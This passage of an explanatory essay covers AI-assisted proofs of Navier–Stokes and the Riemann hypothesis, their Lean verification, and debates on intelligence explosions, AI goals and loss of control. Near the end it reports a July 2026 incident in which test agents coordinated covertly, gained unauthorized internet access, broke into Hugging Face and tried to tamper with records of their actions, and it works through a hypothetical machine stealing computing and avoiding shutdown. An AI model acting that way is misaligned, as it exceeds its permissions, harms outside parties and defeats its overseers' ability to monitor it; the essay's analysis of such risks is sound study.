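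OpenAI's result concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which the official statement of the prize problem allows. But people had already made much of the progress. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had, hours earlier, posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In December the Israeli newspaper Globes, drawing on a BBC report, wrote that mathematicians trusted OpenAI's proof less than the later Riemann proof, partly because of claims that the company had relied on earlier work more than it admitted.

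On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming the stronger result that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Within days, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released.

In October OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes work. (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.) Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. One manuscript contained the quasi-Riemann result whose argument Radziwiłł later summarised in half a page. Hindustan Times quotes Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, who said it combined many ideas that people had already toyed with but hadn't had "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together".

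### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

Primes become rarer along the number line. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that this estimate is never far wrong. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

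√x × ln x / 8π.

For x = 1,000,000, this limit is about 550, while the actual error is about 130, out of 78,498 primes. A computer can confirm the limit for individual values of x, but only a proof can cover all of them.

Riemann stated the hypothesis using his zeta function, which takes complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that these other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1, which is a much weaker claim than Riemann's.

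### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge found a Lean proof of the hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof also proves a generalised version, which gives similar information about primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. He published 17 million lines of code and a four-page note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

The starting point was a 1969 method by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The method limits the number of points on a curve, roughly like this:

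1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every point to be counted, and make each of these zeros a repeated one.
2. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, if a fourfold zero counts as four.
3. So if the polynomial has a fourfold zero at every point, there are at most three points.

A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, so calculus can detect it. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so for decades the method didn't carry over to Riemann's original problem.

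Alpöge writes that he had a simplified version of the problem in which two different ideas worked together. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem, where they looked at chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and said there were tens of such moments.

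Alpöge says he chose the approach and credits Claude with much of what made it work. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times, he admits he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

His note is the main evidence for this division of work. He works for the company that sells Claude, so he has an incentive to exaggerate what Claude did, but few mathematicians would want to admit that they couldn't explain their own most important theorem. The partnership lasted about six weeks, by Port's account. The computing may have cost millions of dollars, according to researchers cited in Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026).

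### The four checks

A Lean file can compile without errors and still fail to prove the result stated in its title. The code might define the hypothesis wrongly, prove some other statement, or exploit a bug in Lean. In September the security company Trail of Bits had published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof.

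The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, applied four criteria that a blog on computer-checked proofs had set out eight days before the announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their results:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
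2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Volunteers wrote a separate file with only the statement in it, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel (the small part of the program that checks each step) accepted the raw proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

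The fourth check guards against bugs of the kind Trail of Bits found, because separately written checkers are unlikely to share the same mistake. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All of them worked on an exported copy containing only data, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't affect the result. The copy is about 62 gigabytes, and according to Sutherland one checker processed it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

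The communities announced their "full confidence" on 21 November. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Sutherland's checks also cover the generalised one. Before the certificate appeared, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* After these checks, there seems little reason to put it lower.

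### Making the proof readable

Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure for weeks. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he admitted on 23 November that the figure was a joke and that the code contained much that the proof didn't need.

Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, both of which passed independent computer checks. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read, while the other has about 76,000. At a line a minute for eight hours a day, the shorter one would take about five months to read, compared with a century for the original.

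Explanations in ordinary mathematical language followed. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a fifteen-step outline by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. A central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by something very large but can't be large. That is a contradiction unless they are zero, just as a whole number smaller than 100 can't be a multiple of 100 unless it is zero. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page account, though the version dated 22 November leaves several intermediate results unproved. AI did much of the work on two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and at the start of December nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

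Mathematicians have a lot to read, but they do not have a finished proof written by a person, or one that others have read through and accepted. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the proof. Whether this makes the proof a lesser achievement is a separate question from whether it is correct.

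### Masullo's draft and the prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, appeared online. He had worked on it without AI for almost twelve years, aiming to cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof does, and hadn't planned to release it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, told the Washington Post that staying silent would have strengthened the belief that human creativity needs AI. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand.

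The draft is unfinished at a crucial point. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several people had also reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad considers the proof credible and without major gaps, but Ravi Vakil, who posted the draft on his blog, takes no position on whether its strategy is correct. If other mathematicians can complete the draft, it will show that people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, perhaps only a year or so later, but it doesn't show this yet.

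The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying the rules come from "a pre-AI era". According to Port, a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and then survive two years of scrutiny before the institute considers an award. The rules allow several people to share the money but don't mention AI. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

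### How much depended on the mathematician

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, called the Riemann proof the work of "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* uses the term "centaur science" for such partnerships, in which people and machines make discoveries neither could make alone.

There is some evidence that Claude needed Alpöge's help. Earlier in 2026, someone asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude couldn't prove it but found a smaller new result about the zeta function. This isn't a fair test of what Alpöge added, because the later attempt used an unreleased version of Claude and could draw on OpenAI's October results. To measure his contribution, someone would have to give the same model the same starting material without his help.

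Some difficult proofs may not need such a person. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents apparently had much less expert guidance, though they benefited from years of human work on the same problem. A mathematician who chooses the right approach narrows the search enormously, and so does one who published a useful idea ten years earlier. We can describe who supplied which step, but dividing the credit into percentages would be fairly arbitrary.

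### Research without an exact test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that no proof checker could grade. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 took on the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A second attempt at one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

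Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may judge too harshly work that competes with their own. Stronger models have also appeared since July. Still, the study is useful because it shows that the agents could build and run what a project needed without producing a paper that the people who knew the subject best would accept. Lean can reject large numbers of bad proofs before a person sees them, but nobody has a program that does the same for pointless experiments.

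This makes it hard to predict how well models will do in other fields from their results in mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. That combination would seem strange in a person. A wedding involves vague wishes, relatives who change their minds, and only one attempt. A model's training can include millions of proofs that a computer has checked, but there is no comparable way to check millions of weddings.

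Forecasts of what machines will fail at have a poor record, though. In October 2026 Terence Tao suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in 2035. A group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mistakes this large are a good reason not to claim that machines will never do a particular task, but they don't show that progress elsewhere will be equally fast.

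### Which comparisons machines have won

Machines play chess and Go better than any person, although programs such as KataGo have occasional weaknesses. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra can solve research-level problems from more specialities than one mathematician could learn. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that machines can turn known mathematics into checked code far faster than people can. In these comparisons, machines clearly outperform individuals or small teams.

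The Riemann proof succeeded where every mathematician who had tried since 1859 had failed. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. But a mathematician working with a machine found the proof, and those who had failed worked mostly without one. The proof therefore shows that AI has changed what mathematicians can achieve, but not that a machine alone can beat a mathematician who has the same machine.

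The time and computation used also matter if intelligence means getting results efficiently. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours can beat a mathematician who works for ten years, but each agent may still be less efficient than she is. Nobody has published a comparison between them that counts both the computing used in training and the human research the agents learned from.

On ARC-AGI-3, machines using the standard harness still do worse than people at games that need no special knowledge. METR's results show models finishing many software tasks that take experts more than a day, but the threshold is a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an expert. In the small study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed to satisfy researchers in machine learning, the field that produced the agents. To meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a machine would have to outperform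 the best people in practically every field, including those where only people can judge whether an answer is good.

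## What would follow: self-improvement, goals and control

Machine-learning research matters more than most fields in which a machine might outdo people, because success in it produces better machines. Good and Chalmers both relied on this. A system that helps with AI research leads to a better system, which then helps more with the next one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call such a loop an "intelligence explosion" when it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

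### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose that AI capability doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months and the third about 7.7. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the doublings never stop, but growth keeps slowing. The table gives the months needed in each of these cases, and when every doubling takes a year.

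| Doublings | Capability | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 times | 40 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 54 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | about a million times | 59 | 240 | 2,240 |

A thousandfold gain takes four and a half years at a ratio of 0.8 and 26 years at 1.2. A millionfold gain takes just under five years at 0.8 and 187 years at 1.2. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is about whether this ratio is above or below 1, and how long it would stay there.

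### What sets the ratio

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of their software lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. The extra researchers speed up progress. But the company has already found the easier improvements, and this slows progress down. Chan and colleagues estimate both effects by averaging figures that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of AI research:

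1. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40, or about 2.64.
2. The greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^1.01, or about 2.01.
3. The pace therefore rises by a factor of about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or about 0.76 times as long.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

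The data behind this are weak. The first exponent divided by the second is the "returns to research effort", r, and progress speeds up when r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three the 90 per cent range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly. Some apparent improvements in software may have worked only because of that extra computing power, in which case the true r is lower.

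The exponent of 1.40 is odd too, because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that in the standard economic theory this exponent is at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If we lower it to 1 but keep r the same, the ratio rises from 0.76 to about 0.82, so progress would still accelerate, but less sharply.

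Computing power may matter more than any of this. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. OpenAI could therefore run about 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. But researchers also need computers for their experiments, and 20 million of them sharing one company's machines might spend most of their time waiting for results. The little evidence available suggests that better software can't produce an explosion by itself if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has shown whether they do, and in some cases people can already use very small experiments to predict what will work at large scale.

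Tasks that AI can't do also delay the rest of a project, as slow experiments do in laboratory science. If writing code takes half the time in a research project, even instant coding could only halve the total. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, code review is already delaying work at Anthropic because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

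### When the loop can't get any shorter

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff gave an extreme version of the arithmetic of self-improvement, which Ord retells. In his scenario, artificial researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. After four years their speed is infinite.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. Growth to infinity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. Large training runs now take three months or more, and at that rate a company can train at most twenty new systems in 60 months. Each can be a huge improvement on the last, but capability will still be finite at the end.

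In the 0.8 example, the seventh doubling ends about 47 months in, and each one after it would take less than three months. If those later doublings each took a three-month training run instead, there would be eleven doublings in total by month 60. Capability would still be finite, but it would have risen about two-thousandfold, compared with 32-fold if every doubling had taken a year.

Ord expects growth to speed up until the loop runs about as fast as machines can run it, continue at that rate for a while, and then level off. It might level off well below the best possible intelligence because of the limits of the chips, the training data or the kind of algorithm. He also warns that some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that never failed at the sort of computer task METR sets would have an infinite time horizon on METR's measure, yet it might still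 learn new things more slowly than a person.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that what a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings and culture as well as its brain. He thought most human ability is in books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would add little. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because scientists build instruments and computers that make later scientists more productive. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he estimated that progress has been roughly linear.

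*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, by researchers at Google, supports part of Chollet's point, arguing that every earlier intelligence explosion was social and that the next one will be too. But a company running millions of copies of a model, all able to read everything people have written, already has something like a society. Chollet's point is therefore a stronger objection to a single brilliant AI working in isolation than to the loop that Chan and colleagues describe.

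His argument from science is harder to answer. One reply is that scientific discoveries have done little to increase the number of scientists, who take over twenty years to raise and train. Chan and colleagues say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and that at the present rate of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years. Whether that would be enough again depends on r, so the history of science doesn't settle the question.

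In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticizes the growth assumptions of Chalmers and Bostrom, including Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Thorstad thinks the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time is extraordinary and needs very good evidence. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas become harder to find, one slow part can hold up a whole process, and physics limits what hardware can do.

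His evidence that ideas get harder to find includes the well-known finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over that period, while the number of researchers needed doubled only a little more than four times. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the supply of researchers, the supply would have grown far faster than the need for them. So ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. The chip industry had no such supply of researchers, and factories take years to build, so its history is no reason to expect an explosion either.

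Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and it isn't clear which scale is the natural one. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also makes "capability doubles" vaguer than the table suggests.

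Thorstad is right that nobody has good evidence for decades of acceleration, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. But they are worried about a much shorter period, and ten doublings might be enough to cause problems.

### What AI companies have measured

According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that Claude leads, completing the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. Despite these increases, Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

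The two results are compatible, because the work that an AI leads may be the easier part or may not be what limits progress. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to orchard robots that quickly pick the low-hanging fruit. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no more people or computing power. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

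1. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score.
2. It also uses up easier ideas, so research has to become about twice as productive for the next doubling to arrive as quickly.
3. The 4.5 points therefore have to roughly double research productivity, which takes about 15 per cent a point.
4. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them four times as productive.
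5. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive.

By this estimate, the loop was not yet sustaining itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to how heavily the company relied on another staff survey, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the recent figure is higher. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

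They also distinguish between narrow and broad acceleration. An AI system might improve quickly at mathematics, programming and refining its own training, because a computer can check the results, but much more slowly at everything else. That would fit some of the evidence so far. Models have solved mathematical problems open for decades, but their record in machine-learning research is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced work that the original researchers rejected.

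Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in November with an update entitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Differences in the events being forecast explain only part of the gap.

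People outside the companies may find it hard to tell who is right. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the useful data come from what companies choose to release. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

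### Can any intelligence have any goal?

We cannot infer what machines will try to do from how fast they improve. In his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could in principle care about curing disease or about making as many paperclips as possible.

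Chess programs make it easy to believe that the same intelligence can serve different goals. A program searches for the moves that lead to the highest score. If someone reverses the sign of the score, the same program searches just as skilfully for ways to lose. AIXI's formula likewise works for whatever rewards the environment sends.

Some philosophers reply that a chess program is a poor model of an intelligent mind. They think a mind that fully understood morality would also want to act on it, so a superintelligence wouldn't turn people into paperclips. In a 2022 article, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon similarly objected that the case for AI risk uses two different ideas of intelligence. In that argument, the machine has to be intelligent enough to outwit humanity at everything, but it apparently can't ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

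This complaint doesn't quite work, because the machine could ask the question, answer it well, and then carry on as before. A con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and even use that understanding to find victims. Anyone who denies that machines could be like this must explain why understanding would have to change a machine's goal.

A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, while engineers don't choose goals at random. Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so they are far more likely to end up with something like human aims than with the goal of making paperclips. This is a good objection to treating orthogonality as a prediction, since the thesis shows little more than that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The objection is only partly reassuring, though, because a system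 trained on ratings might learn to please the raters, which is close to what the trainers wanted but not the same.

### Why a theorem prover might want more computers

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, because these help with most goals. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

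Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove a certain theorem. It estimates a 50 per cent chance of success with its present computers, 70 per cent with ten times as many, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to get more computers and to avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it either goal. It would have the same reasons if its goal were to cure a disease and the odds were similar.

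A machine that would benefit from more computers may still do better not to steal them. Suppose it would have a 70 per cent chance of finding a proof with the stolen computers, but a one-in-three chance of being noticed and switched off if it tried to take them. Its overall chance of a proof would be two-thirds of 70 per cent, or about 47 per cent, which is lower than its chance without stealing. If the machine becomes more skilful and the risk falls to one in ten, its chance with theft rises to 63 per cent, and theft becomes the better plan. Good behaviour from a weak system may therefore be a poor guide to how a stronger system with the same goal would behave.

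In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. It converts the solar system into computing equipment, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The lack of a disaster doesn't refute Bostrom, because Claude was working with a mathematician and wasn't a superintelligence with a single goal. A machine with only that goal might never be completely certain of a proof, and might keep building computers to check it again.

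That depends on the machine having the goal of as much certainty as possible, regardless of cost. Engineers might instead build systems whose goal is to produce a proof by Friday for no more than a thousand dollars, with no goals about what happens afterwards. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a broader doubt in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some tendency to keep its options open, but a much weaker one than predictions of near-certain disaster require. Most desires wouldn't give an agent reason to take over the world if it couldn't do so, or if it had an easier way to get what it wanted.

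The best evidence on real systems is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on tests of hacking ability, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues report that agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Agents with an ordinary task gained unauthorized access because it was useful for the task, much as Omohundro predicted. The incident is weaker evidence about self-preservation or goals that last beyond a single task.

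Checking programs before running them can't remove the danger completely, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it is harmful. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved this in 2021 using the halting problem.

### What people expect to happen

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who is in charge of AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Outlook India. Common Dreams reports that he warned that people might lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter" than they are in every field, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down. Wang can presumably see models that the public can't, so his opinion carries some weight, but because his laboratory exists to build superintelligence, he also has an interest in people believing that it can.

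Many AI researchers share his fear of losing control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades is well above 50 per cent, but only if companies race without restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said at a summit organised by NDTV that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, though he called present abilities "spiky". These figures estimate different things and none comes from a tested model, so they are evidence that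 well-informed people are worried but don't measure the danger.

Self-improvement adds the risk that a system with slightly wrong goals will pass them on to its successors while people play less and less part in the work. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, rare faults might accumulate, becoming more frequent and less well understood. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also expects enormous benefits for science and healthcare.

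If people do keep control, it may rest with very few of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that success would create the most intense concentration of power in history, with superintelligences obeying "a tiny handful of people". A fast self-improvement loop makes this more likely because it magnifies small leads. A company three months ahead of its rival has a system about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Chan and colleagues add that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and would need fewer of them if machines did the work.

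Others emphasize the benefits more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, says that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, including medical advances that greatly lengthen healthy life. Experiments, factories and regulators would slow some of this progress, and may slow the remedies more than the dangers. For example, Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

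Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the plants around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread about as slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will have time to control it through ordinary means such as audits and limits on what a system may do.

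The economic evidence mostly supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

But slow adoption by insurers and hospitals doesn't slow the loop, because the loop runs inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about those few companies even if they are right about nearly all the rest of the economy. In that case, most people would see little change until a system emerged that was far more capable than anything they had used, and the slow adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would begin only then.
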